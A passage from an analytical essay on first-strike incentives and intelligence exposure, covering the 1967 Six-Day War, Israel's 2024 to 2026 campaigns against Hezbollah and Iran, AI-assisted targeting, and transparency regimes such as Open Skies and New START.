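Sources differ on how many aircraft the Arab air forces lost, partly because some count only combat aircraft and others count everything. Kurtulus cites a figure of 304 Egyptian aircraft destroyed out of 419. The Israeli military says its first wave destroyed 197. Cooper and Baker report a claim of 196 destroyed on the ground but could confirm only 140. Lebanon lost one fighter. Israel's losses are also uncertain. Cooper and Baker count ten aircraft lost in the first wave, while Jones gives 26 for the first two days in one place and 35 in another.

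### Why Egypt did not strike first

In the island crisis, an exposed state that knew it was exposed had a reason to fire early. Egypt was exposed but apparently did not know it. The CIA found aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip in the open, with little sign of attempts to disperse them, camouflage them or build more protective walls, although most people expected the 1967 crisis to end in war. Britain and France had destroyed Egyptian aircraft on the ground in 1956. Israel learned from that campaign and began building underground shelters for its fighters, but Egypt seems to have changed nothing.

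Egypt's confidence may have encouraged it to provoke the crisis. *The Six-Day War* (CIA, 1967) says that Nasser had probably come to believe his forces had improved. Like the Russians in 1904, he took a risk he might have avoided if he had known what his opponent could do.

Israel tried to hide the coming attack from Egypt. It sent 30,000 reservists home in the last week of May, though perhaps partly to save money. On 3 June the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told reporters that diplomacy must have a chance. The next day, after deciding to attack, the cabinet announced that its ambassador was returning to Washington to continue talks. Only days earlier, an Israeli official had complained to the head of the CIA that Israel had lost the advantage of surprise by delaying (Robarge, 2005, *Getting it Right*).

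Egypt's allies also knew little about what was happening. Israel planned to deal with Egypt first and counted on poor communications between the Arab states to give it time. King Hussein of Jordan entered the war after hearing false reports of Egyptian success. Around midday, Syrian aircraft attacked a crop-dusting strip in northern Israel and destroyed a dummy aircraft. A Jordanian raid destroyed one transport.

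The case is therefore good evidence that a clear view of a rival can tempt a state to strike, but it does not support the claim that exposure leads the exposed state to strike first. Temptation alone was not enough to make Israel attack. Israel had been preparing the attack for about five years and flying over Egyptian territory for months, yet it acted only after Egypt had moved its army and closed the straits. Its cabinet first postponed action on 23 May to try diplomacy.

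### Preemptive or preventive

Whether the attack was preemptive or preventive depends on how soon Israel's leaders expected Egypt to strike. Israel's cabinet described it in preemptive terms, saying that the armies of Egypt, Syria and Jordan were in position for an attack that threatened the country's existence. Reiter also counted it as one of the three preemptive wars he identified. The distinction affects whether the attack was legal. The introduction to a legal study of the war, published online by Cambridge University Press (2013), discusses how far in the future an expected attack can be before a first strike no longer counts as self-defence.

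American intelligence was much less alarmed than Israel's cabinet. On 23 May the CIA judged that Israel could defend itself against attacks on every front at once, or hold three fronts while attacking on a fourth. Two days later, Israel sent Washington an estimate that its forces were badly outgunned. Within five hours, CIA analysts replied that Israel would not give its own leaders such an estimate and was probably using it to win American weapons and support. President Lyndon Johnson later recalled telling the Israeli foreign minister that if Egypt attacked, "you will whip hell out of them".

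But a state that expects to win may still preempt to reduce its losses, and the CIA's figures gave Israel a reason to do so. The CIA's judgement that Egyptian forces in Sinai held defensive positions is better evidence against an imminent Egyptian attack. Egypt's best armoured division was behind the mountain passes, and its vice president was due in Washington on 7 June for talks.

Kurtulus proposes three conditions that a preemptive war must meet: an acute crisis with forces on high alert, rough equality in offensive strength, and vulnerable offensive weapons on both sides. He accepts that the two sides were roughly equal but thinks the crisis had eased by June and that Israel's sheltered aircraft were not vulnerable. His evidence that the crisis had eased includes Israel's deceptions, which were meant to mislead Egypt and don't show what Israel believed. The CIA's view that Israel could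 lose up to half its air force weakens his claim that the aircraft were not vulnerable. The third condition would also mean that a state with well-hidden forces could never preempt, even if its rival was about to bomb its cities.

Kurtulus has better evidence in what Israeli leaders discussed. Several worried most that Israel would lose its long-term ability to deter its neighbours. They also considered seizing Gaza to trade for the reopening of the straits, which would have been odd if they expected an invasion within days. CIA analysts reported in *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis*, dated 3 June 1967, a growing belief in Israel that time was running out and that the country must soon either strike or obtain firm Western guarantees.

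Some historians reject this reading. Glickman (2017) objects that textbooks have rewritten the war's history, and the military historian Eric Hammel thinks it was too dangerous for Israel to wait for the larger Egyptian forces to move. According to the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six Day War* (2017), the usual view is that blunders and misperceptions led both governments into a war neither wanted.

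The evidence best fits a preventive attack with an unusually short horizon. Israel's leaders feared what would happen over the following weeks, and perhaps years, more than an attack that morning. This conclusion is tentative because the minutes of the decisive cabinet meetings were still classified when Kurtulus wrote. The two fears may also be hard to separate in a crisis, since a government that expects its position to worsen and thinks war is coming anyway may not ask which one it is acting on.

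### Israel's reported nuclear preparations

Israel seems to have been frightened despite its advantages. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Israel's Secret Plan to Nuke the Egyptian Desert* (2017) reports that in May 1967 Israel assembled its first nuclear devices, two or three crude ones. Some officials drew up a plan, Operation Shimshon (Samson), to explode one in the Sinai desert as a demonstration if the country faced defeat.

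The main witness is Yitzhak Ya'akov, the officer who told Avner Cohen in a 1999 interview that he had drafted the plan. A second witness, former radiation-safety officer Elie Geisler, recalled being assigned in late May to guard a radioactive "package". His account supports the claim that Israel prepared a device but gives little indication of how seriously anyone took the plan to use it. Oren, by then an Israeli minister, rejected the report, according to JTA's *Six Day War expert Michael Oren rejects NYT report* (2017). The Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo* says that the idea lasted about 24 hours and never became feasible. Even the Wilson Center, which published much of the testimony, says the plan did not come close to being carried out.

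If Israel did assemble the devices, it was preparing for the possibility of catastrophe even though it could see its rival clearly and American analysts expected it to win. Israel's leaders knew where Egypt's aircraft were, but they still did not know whether their own attack would work.

### Why a nuclear strike would be harder

According to figures Kurtulus cites, Israel won easily even though about 115 Egyptian aircraft survived, more than a quarter of the force. Those aircraft could not prevent Israel from controlling the air. If the same share of the 60 launchers in the island crisis survived, 16 could still fire. Israel claimed to have destroyed 196 aircraft in its first wave, but Cooper and Baker could confirm only 140. That gap made little difference in 1967, but a similar error would be disastrous for a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival.

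Israel could also attack again to hit what it had missed. After the first wave, a reconnaissance aircraft photographed the Egyptian airfields, and more than 100 aircraft took part in a second wave. A nuclear attacker would have only minutes to do the same before surviving missiles were launched. It would also have to find hidden missile trucks and submarines, whereas Israel's targets were large, fixed airfields full of unprotected aircraft.

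Failure would also have been less catastrophic for Israel than for a state attacking a nuclear power. The worst immediate danger to Israel's cities was probably Egypt's 30 Tu-16 bombers, which Israel put at the top of its target list and destroyed. They could have killed many people with conventional bombs but could not have destroyed the country in an hour, so Israel could accept a risk that would be reckless for such a state.

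The success was also hard to repeat. Egypt had learned how exposed it was, and after 1967 it and Syria strengthened their air defences with Soviet help. Israeli planners no longer expected to destroy an enemy's air force on the ground at the start of a war.

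## Israel's penetration of Hezbollah and Iran, 2024 to 2026

In its recent wars with Hezbollah and Iran, Israel again knew much more about its enemies than they knew about it. Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party and armed group that Iran supports. Neither Hezbollah nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but both hid missiles on trucks, underground or in houses. They therefore resembled the lagging state in the island crisis more than Egypt did in 1967, when it parked its aircraft in the open.

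### The attack that Israel called off

Hezbollah began firing rockets into northern Israel on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Israeli intelligence officials feared that a much larger attack was imminent. *As Hezbollah threat loomed, Israel built up its spy agencies*, by Goldman, Bergman and colleagues, reports that Israel prepared to prevent the larger attack by killing Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, whom it expected to find in a bunker in Beirut.

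Israeli aircraft were reportedly in the air on 11 October when President Joe Biden told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to stand down. AP reported that Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief in Israel's war cabinet, gave objections inside the cabinet more credit for stopping the attack. He thought it would have been a "strategic mistake" and would probably have started a regional war.

Israel knew where Nasrallah was, but apparently not what he intended. According to Israel National News, his successor, Naim Qassem, later said that Hezbollah's ruling council had chosen a limited "support front" over a full-scale war. Qassem has an interest in making Hezbollah look restrained, but the limited fighting of the following months supports his account. Despite its better intelligence, Israel had come close to starting a war because it feared an attack that Hezbollah had probably decided against.

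### Launchers hit before a barrage

At the end of July 2024, Israel killed Fuad Shukr, Hezbollah's military chief, and waited for Hezbollah to retaliate. Early on 25 August, Israel detected preparations for a large rocket attack and sent about 100 aircraft to bomb some 40 places in southern Lebanon. If Israel read those preparations correctly, the bombing was preemptive in the strict sense.

The Israeli military said it had destroyed thousands of launcher barrels. One launcher can hold dozens of barrels, so it probably destroyed far fewer launchers. Hezbollah still fired hundreds of rockets and drones, most of them after the Israeli attack had begun, according to an Israeli spokesman quoted in AFP's *Israel says 'struck thousands' of Hezbollah rocket launchers in south Lebanon* (2024).

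*Mapping the 25 August Israel and Hezbollah attacks* (2024), by the conflict monitor ACLED, concludes that the Israeli strike probably prevented much of Hezbollah's planned retaliation. But Hezbollah also held back its precision missiles and did not try to hit civilians, so the light damage in Israel reflects restraint as well as lost launchers. Both sides still wanted to avoid a full-scale war, and the fighting returned to its earlier level for three weeks.

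### Exploding pagers and radios

Hezbollah's leaders knew that Israel might be listening to them and feared that it could turn ordinary mobile phones into tracking devices, so they looked for equipment that nobody could hack. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, secretly supplied them with equipment it had compromised. The Washington Post (2024) reconstructed the operation from interviews with Israeli, Arab and American officials. From 2015 the Mossad planted two-way radios in Lebanon that contained explosives and gave Israel complete access to Hezbollah's communications, and for nine years Israel used them only to listen.

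Later, a saleswoman who knew nothing of the Israeli plot offered Hezbollah a rugged pager with a large battery, and Hezbollah bought 5,000. Each battery pack hid a small amount of explosive. Israeli officials believe Hezbollah took some of the pagers apart, and may even have X-rayed them, without finding the explosive. Hezbollah had correctly suspected that it was exposed, but the pagers it adopted as a countermeasure gave Israel a way to injure thousands of its members at once.

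Israel set off the pagers on 17 September 2024 and the radios the next day. The explosions killed at least 40 people, including a child, and injured more than 2,900, according to L'Orient Today's *Eliminating Nasrallah 'broke the Axis of Resistance,' says Benjamin Netanyahu* (2025).

### Whether fear of discovery set the date

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure usually refers to the exposed side's weapons, but secret access to an enemy can create the same pressure on the side that has it. In Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024), three American officials said Israel attacked because it feared Hezbollah might have discovered the plot. Israel had planned to save the pagers for the start of an all-out war. One official, describing the reason Israel had given Washington, called it "a use it or lose it moment".

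On 11 September Israel learned that some devices had gone to Iran for inspection, and on 16 September Netanyahu met his security chiefs to decide what to do, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* (2024). Netanyahu said in April 2025 that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to be scanned and that he had expected the scan to take a day. He therefore began the Lebanon campaign three weeks early, although the army still needed time to prepare. Hezbollah's Qassem partly confirmed the story. All Israel News quotes him as saying that anomalies had led the group to examine the pagers and try to break one open.

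These accounts do not fully agree. Israel's wait from 11 to 17 September is odd if a scan took one day. The Jerusalem Post reported at the time that the attackers had picked the date carefully and were not reacting to a sudden discovery by Hezbollah. Israeli officials may also have wanted to present a chosen escalation as unavoidable. Still, American officials, Netanyahu and Hezbollah's leader all describe growing suspicion about the pagers, so fear of discovery probably determined the date. That fear explains less about why Israel escalated, since the heads of the Mossad and military intelligence had been urging a short campaign against Hezbollah since August.

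The risk of losing secret access to an enemy can lead a government to start a war it already favours sooner, but it should not persuade one that would otherwise prefer peace. Suppose the pagers are worth 100 points to Israel in a well-prepared October campaign but only 70 in September, and that the war itself does Israel 40 points of harm. Attacking then gains Israel 60 points in October or 30 in September. If Hezbollah finds the explosives first, Israel calls off the campaign and gains nothing. Israel should therefore attack in September if it thinks the chance of discovery before October is above 50%. But if the war does 80 points of harm, attacking in September leaves Israel 10 points worse off, so it should not attack then, even if it is certain to lose the pagers by waiting.

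Israel's leaders disagreed about which of these positions they were in. Some senior officers warned of a full-scale war in Lebanon while the army was still fighting in Gaza. One political official told the Mossad that Israel could not base such an escalation on "a toy". The Mossad's chief, David Barnea, later said that Netanyahu had decided against the prevailing view in the meeting (Eichner, *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation*).

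The radios followed the same pattern. Earlier in 2024, Israel had used a drone to kill a Hezbollah technician who suspected the radios contained explosives. After the pagers exploded, Israel learned that Hezbollah had begun to suspect the radios, so it detonated them too. Yoav Gallant, then the defence minister, said only about 200 worked effectively because the rest were in storage, according to Jewish Insider's *Gallant* (2025).

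Gallant thinks Israel should have set off the radios on 11 October 2023, when it had 15,000 in place. Barnea disagrees, because most of the radios were in warehouses then too and the first shipment of pagers had contained only 500. By September 2024, Israel could detonate ten times as many pagers and twice as many radios. Israel's secret access had grown more valuable for years, which was a reason to wait, but it then nearly lost its value within days.

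### The killing of Nasrallah

The Mossad had tracked Nasrallah's movements for years, but Israel held off attacking him because it was certain his death would bring all-out war. The success of the pager attack made Israeli leaders more confident that they could defeat Hezbollah. Then they learned of a plan to move Nasrallah to a bunker that would be harder to hit, so their intelligence on his movements too was about to lose its value. On 27 September Israeli aircraft bombed his underground command centre in Beirut and killed him.

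Israeli intelligence suggests that Nasrallah doubted until the end that Israel would try to kill him, because he thought it did not want an all-out war. He had been right about this for years. Netanyahu said in Ynetnews' *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers* that Nasrallah had also counted on Israel not to bomb the private homes where he stored missiles. By Netanyahu's account, Israel broke into Lebanese television broadcasts to warn residents, then destroyed most of Hezbollah's stockpile in six or seven hours. Israel evidently knew where many of the missiles were before that day, so the change was in what its government was willing to attack.

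Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire on 27 November. Lebanese authorities counted more than 4,000 dead since October 2023, and Amnesty International accused Israel of war crimes over four strikes on residential buildings that killed at least 49 civilians.

### The June 2025 attack on Iran

Iran had counted on Hezbollah's rockets to deter an Israeli attack on Iran. Al Majalla's *How Israel pulled off its unprecedented strike on Iran* (2025) points out that Israel was much freer to strike once Hezbollah was so weakened. The attack that began on 13 June 2025 was mainly preventive. Israel wanted to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons and did not expect an Iranian attack that week. Its penetration of Iran gave it an opportunity to attack more than a reason to do so.

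Israel spent at least three years preparing its attack on Iran, a former intelligence officer told AP (*How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI*). The Mossad smuggled hundreds of drones carrying explosives into Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Israel Hayom's *How Mossad managed to attack Iran from within* (2025). Just after midnight, drones hidden inside Iran attacked radars and communications. Minutes later, more than 200 aircraft struck over 100 nuclear and military targets, including senior commanders, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. Iran took hours to respond.

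Israel then targeted Iran's missile launchers. By 16 June it claimed to have destroyed 120, a third of the total, implying an initial force of about 360. The previous night, Israeli aircraft had hit 20 missiles shortly before launch, according to Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025). By 19 June Israel claimed to have destroyed between half and two thirds of the launchers, but Iran was still firing and had begun to use more advanced missiles, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2025). Israel also said it had prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

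All these figures come from the attacker and should be treated with caution, given the inflated claims of 1991 and 1999. The number of missiles Iran fired is easier to check, and it fell. CSIS counts 150 in the first two waves and tens in each of the next ones. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, gives 120 missiles on the second day and 22 on the last, but says nobody can tell how many launches Israel prevented.

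Lost launchers cannot fully explain this decline. If Israel had destroyed two thirds of the force, Iran still had about 120 launchers, more than five for every missile it fired on the last day. Some may have been trapped in blocked tunnels or out of contact with their commanders. Crews may also have stayed hidden because Israel controlled the sky, or Iran may have been saving missiles. In a conventional war, where the defender needs to fire repeatedly, forcing launchers to stay hidden is nearly as good as destroying them. This is much less useful against nuclear missiles, because a crew only has to come out once to launch one.

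### The war of 2026

After June 2025, Iran's leaders knew how exposed they were. They had eight months to adapt before the United States and Israel attacked together on 28 February 2026. ISW (2026) cites an American official as saying that the two countries carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. One of those strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his command compound in Tehran.

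Khamenei's death shows that a government may gain little from knowing it is exposed. In *After Khamenei*, Vatanka (2026) sees "hubris" in a regime that knew foreign intelligence services had penetrated it. The regime had tightened security after the 2025 war, but The Insider's *Managing chaos* (2026) judges those measures insufficient.

Iran did better at preparing to fight without its leaders. Under its mosaic defence doctrine, which dates from 2005, semi-independent regional units can keep fighting when orders from above stop. On 28 February Iran fired about 170 ballistic missiles at Israel, compared with about 500 in the whole 2025 war, according to Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute. Kasapoglu also notes that such operations require leaders to delegate authority in advance. Iran also attacked American bases and Gulf Arab states.

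Delegating power to local commanders let Iran keep firing after it lost its supreme leader. It does not seem to have let Iran fire far more, since the opening attack on Israel was only slightly larger than the first two waves of 2025. It may also have made large attacks harder to organise. Iranian fire at Israel fell sharply on the second day, and ISW suspected that units were struggling to coordinate. Experts told RFE/RL that delegation increased the risk of miscalculation.

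### What the bombing missed

A week into the war, Israel estimated that it had put more than 60% of Iran's launchers out of action, according to Israel Hayom (2026). Two weeks later, a missile crew emerged to fire from an area that had been quiet for most of the war. Israel had found many of the large missile bases but struggled to find small missile crews. The Jerusalem Post attributed part of the difficulty to Iran's size, about three times that of France.

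In early April, after five weeks of bombing, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN. Israeli officials put the share still operational at about 25%, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. Both estimates could be right, because the Israeli one excluded launchers buried by the bombing and the American one may have included them. If so, about a quarter of Iran's launchers were undamaged but buried and temporarily unusable.

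Burying Iran's missiles blocked access to them only temporarily. By early May Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz, according to classified American assessments described in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). An attacker that seals a tunnel gains weeks to send troops, keep bombing or make peace. In a nuclear war, the attacker would need to be sure that nobody inside could dig the missile out.

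The latest American estimate, from November 2026, gives Iran between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026) reported that Israeli military officials also think Iran has more than 1,500. Ben Ari (2026), writing in Hebrew for Ynet, says this is at least half of what Iran had before the war. Iran has assembled some of these missiles since the bombing, using parts it had stored. American officials have low confidence in the estimate, which still spans a range of 1,000 missiles even after two wars and years of spying.

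### What AI contributed

As far as the public record shows, AI played a limited part in these operations. An Israeli officer said it helped analysts sift quickly through the large amounts of data they had obtained about Iran (Euronews, 2025). An AP investigation published on WAVY found that Israel uses American AI models to search intelligence and intercepted communications for signs of its enemies' movements, and has done so in Gaza and Lebanon. An officer who worked on the Iranian target list described sorting possible targets into groups, such as leadership and infrastructure, and choosing those linked to a threat.

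Most of what made the operations remarkable came from methods other than AI. The Mossad got its pagers into Lebanon through a fake supply chain, recruits planted microphones in Hezbollah's hideouts, and agents smuggled drones into Iran. Israeli aircraft could attack launchers within minutes because they controlled the airspace. AI may have helped find some of the targets, but no published evidence shows how many Israel would have missed without it. A state with the same software but no agents or air superiority could not have repeated these attacks.

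AI's part in the American campaign of 2026 is better known, mostly because of a disaster. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That pace, about one target every 86 seconds, leaves little time to notice errors in old files, though it does not prove that nobody checked the targets. Twenty-one people working around the clock could spend half an hour on each, and planners had probably chosen many of them before the war.

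One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir denies there is evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike, according to The Next Web.

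If the press reports are right, the attackers knew exactly where the building was but not that it was a school. A school stays in one place, and people who live nearby can say what it is used for. A disarming strike would require correctly identifying hundreds of trucks and sheds whose use might change from day to day. Errors would kill people who had nothing to do with the weapons and leave some of the weapons untouched.

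### Temptation without preemption by the weaker side

Israel's penetration of Hezbollah and Iran tempted it to attack, but only in combination with other motives. Israel could have killed Nasrallah years earlier and had booby-trapped radios in place in Lebanon from 2015, but Hezbollah's ability to retaliate helped hold it back. After the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel became less willing to live with enemies on its borders. The pager attack then made killing Nasrallah seem less risky, and Hezbollah's defeat did the same for attacking Iran.

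The weaker side never struck first on a large scale. Ignorance partly explains Hezbollah's restraint. Qassem admitted in L'Orient Today's *'We will not wait indefinitely,' says Qassem* that the group had not known its supply chain was compromised, and said it had since discovered that Israel had been collecting data on it for 17 years. But Hezbollah also feared destruction and American intervention, according to Qassem's account in Meir Amit Center's *Spotlight on Terrorism* (2025), and those fears would have applied even if it had known. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes both Hezbollah and Iran as determined to avoid a wider war, partly because of American threats.

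The ten days between the pager attack and Nasrallah's death are a harder test, because Hezbollah knew it was exposed and, for the first few days, still had most of its missiles. Nasrallah promised retribution, but Hezbollah did not launch the massive missile strike that some Israeli officials had feared. It may have been too disorganised. It may also have been afraid of further security breaches, which American and Israeli officials told Axios might deter it. Nasrallah's belief that Israel did not want an all-out war would have been another reason to wait. These explanations are hard to separate, but none of them involves a rush to fire.

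Iran in February 2026 is the clearest case of a state that knew it was exposed. It had lost many commanders and launchers eight months earlier and could see that another attack was possible. Yet it was negotiating with the United States, and it had prepared to retaliate if it lost its leaders rather than to attack first. The attack came after a round of talks in Geneva. Gulf News (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, claimed a deal had been "within reach" and that the two sides had expected to seal it at their next meeting.

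The threshold model may explain Iran's restraint. Iran's conventional missiles could not disarm Israel or the United States, so firing first would have brought on the war it feared without making that war much less harmful. Iran also had no weapon frightening enough to make its enemies stop. A nuclear-armed state could hope that one nuclear explosion would shock its rival into backing down, so Iran's restraint is only moderate evidence of how such a state would behave.

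The missiles that survived have become more useful as a deterrent because the war showed that bombing could not destroy them all. In November 2026 American officials were weighing the new estimates as they debated whether to resume major attacks. Gulf governments urged them not to, for fear of Iranian retaliation, and President Donald Trump chose to continue sanctions and a naval blockade. Iran had meanwhile improved its intelligence on its enemies and, with help from Russia and other partners, was choosing targets more accurately. The United States had moved many of its forces in the region to Israel to keep them safer.

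## Open Skies and other forms of mutual transparency

Hezbollah and Iran never agreed to let Israel watch them, and they could see little of Israel in return. Some rivals, however, have agreed to let each other watch. Suppose the two states in the island crisis had such an agreement, and the lagging state could send observers to the leading state's bomber bases. The lagging state's launchers would be as exposed as before, but its leaders would no longer have to guess whether crews were loading the bombers.

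In the threshold model, leaders who know their launchers are exposed have a reason to strike first if they put the chance of an attack above 60%. Suppose they put it at 70%, and the observers then report nothing unusual. If observers would notice real preparations 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the estimate falls to about 32%, and the leaders should wait. If observers would notice them only 30% of the time, the estimate falls to about 62%, and the leaders still have a reason to strike.

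Observers also make a surprise attack harder. A government planning one has to hide it from them or turn them away, and turning them away warns the other government. Both governments know what the observers saw, so neither is likely to misjudge what the other has seen, as the leading state did when it misread the trucks.

### Schelling on cooperating with an enemy

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay first published in 1960, argues that enemies can cooperate without trusting each other. Ancient despots who hated one another exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and exchanged spies so that true information would get through. The United States and the Soviet Union both had an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage made war more likely even if both sides had it. The aim was to keep each side's retaliatory weapons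 safe from attack, so an agreement might mean spending more on weapons.

Schelling suggested that each country let the other build radar posts on its territory to give both earlier warning. Each could also host some of the other's observers at important sites, with their own means of reporting home. If a false alarm set off a crisis, these observers could go and look within hours. A government that waited until the crisis began would not have time to choose, train and send them.

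Knowing how many weapons a rival has can also slow an arms race. Schelling imagines two states that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If both have 100 and know it, neither needs more. But suppose each fears that the other has three times as many as it really has. Each then fears 300 and wants more than 150. Once both have 150, each fears 450 and wants more than 225.

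Evidence of how many weapons a state has may also show an enemy where to aim. Schelling warned that a satellite both sides welcomed for its warnings could, a year later, help one of them target a surprise attack. He therefore also considered agreements to give up some surveillance. If missiles hidden on railway lines made both sides safer, for example, both might give up the kinds of surveillance that could find the missiles.

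### The Open Skies treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower made the best-known offer of mutual observation at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev dismissed this as a scheme to spy on his country. The offer was unequal in practice, because Soviet officials could already learn much about American forces from newspapers and public maps, while Americans knew little about Soviet ones. Photographs would also have shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than Americans feared. A year later, the United States began sending U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory without permission.

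President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies on 24 March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies*, each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept, and an active quota, the number it may make. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which has to accept four flights a year, with no single country making more than two of them.

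The observing country gives at least 72 hours' notice before its unarmed aircraft arrives for an Open Skies flight. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* says the observing country must then submit a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The host has four hours to review the plan and may ask for changes only for safety or logistical reasons. Officials from the host country fly on the aircraft, and the visitors must complete the flight within 96 hours of arriving.

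The host cannot close any part of its territory, including military bases, but it can use the three-day notice period to suspend sensitive exercises, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) points out. Three days is enough time to put a secret aircraft in a hangar, but it is much less useful for hiding an army that has spent months gathering at a border, so the treaty is better suited to detecting an invasion than a disarming strike.

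The treaty also limits what the visitors can see. They may use ordinary cameras, video, infrared sensors and radar, but the photographs can show nothing smaller than about 30 centimetres. Some commercial satellites show slightly finer detail. According to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, aircraft have the advantage that they can fly under clouds and choose their routes. The observed country receives the same images as the observer, and every other member can request copies. This sharing is most valuable to countries without satellites of their own. In 2014 Ukraine invited extra flights to help monitor activity along its border with Russia.

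Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights before the United States withdrew in November 2020. Woolf (2000) reported in *The Open Skies Treaty* that virtually all observers expected foreign flights over the United States to pose no threat to its security. Twenty years later, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using photographs from the flights to help it choose targets for precision weapons. American officials also complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic Sea (The Moscow Times, 2020). The United States had responded by shortening flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases to Russian missions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

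The Open Skies Treaty probably did not benefit Russia more than the United States. Woolf cites a State Department figure that the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. But the United States had the best satellites, so it gained less from each flight than its allies did. Russia left the treaty in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine, after the remaining NATO members refused to promise not to share photographs of Russia with the United States.

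### Counting weapons under New START

Open Skies let countries look for anything unusual, whereas New START let the United States and Russia check particular figures. New START limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. Twice a year, they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and the bases where they kept them. Each weapon had its own identifying number. The two countries also sent each other more than 25,000 notices of weapons moving between bases or changing status.

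Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. This kind of sampling can discourage cheating without revealing much. If a state had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. At 20%, the chance would be 89%.

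The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States then stopped sending its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it. Each side now has only satellites and spies to estimate the other's forces.

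### How agreed observation differs from exposure

Under New START, each government learned a great deal about the other's nuclear forces, yet neither appears to have feared that the inspections would help the other disarm it. The leading state's tracking system in the island crisis differs from the two treaties in several ways.

| | Open Skies | New START | One-sided tracking with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
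| Consent | The host accepts a quota of flights | The host accepts inspections | None |
| Return view | Yes, by quota | Yes, on equal terms | Little or none |
| Who has the results | All members can obtain them | Both sides | The leading state |
| Timing | Occasional flights | Lists twice a year, notices and inspections | As close to continuous as possible |
| What it shows | Activity at chosen places | Numbers, types and bases | Where launchers are now |

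The gaps between inspections protect mobile weapons in particular. A launcher can drive away soon after the inspectors leave, and a list of garrisons is of little use for targeting launchers that have dispersed. A government can also withdraw its consent to inspections if they become dangerous, though this may alarm its rival, whereas it cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead without attacking the satellite.

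These protections are enough only if the force could still survive an attack after an enemy has counted it, which is why China, with its smaller arsenal, has objected to such disclosure.

### Russian bombers and the Spider Web raid

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its agents had hidden in trucks parked nearby. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said the operation, called Spider Web, used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and many people claimed Russia had left them in the open because New START required it to.

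New START did not require either side to keep its bombers in the open. Article X forbade each side to conceal weapons in ways that would prevent the other from checking compliance by satellite, but it specifically allowed shelters that protect weapons from the weather. The United States keeps its B-2 bombers in hangars. The mistake may come from the 1991 START treaty, which expired in 2009 and let each side ask the other to display bombers in the open a few times a year.

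Russia had also suspended New START more than two years before the raid, and had been covering bombers with tyres. Some of the aircraft destroyed at Belaya were Tu-22M3 bombers, which were parked in the open even though New START did not count them. It is more likely that the bombers were in the open because hangars for such large aircraft are expensive and Russian commanders did not expect small drones to attack so far from Ukraine. Ukraine could have used commercial satellites to find the bombers without a treaty.

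### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a more serious reason to worry about treaties. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the other side would do better to attack or build more weapons, and sometimes no inspection can do both.

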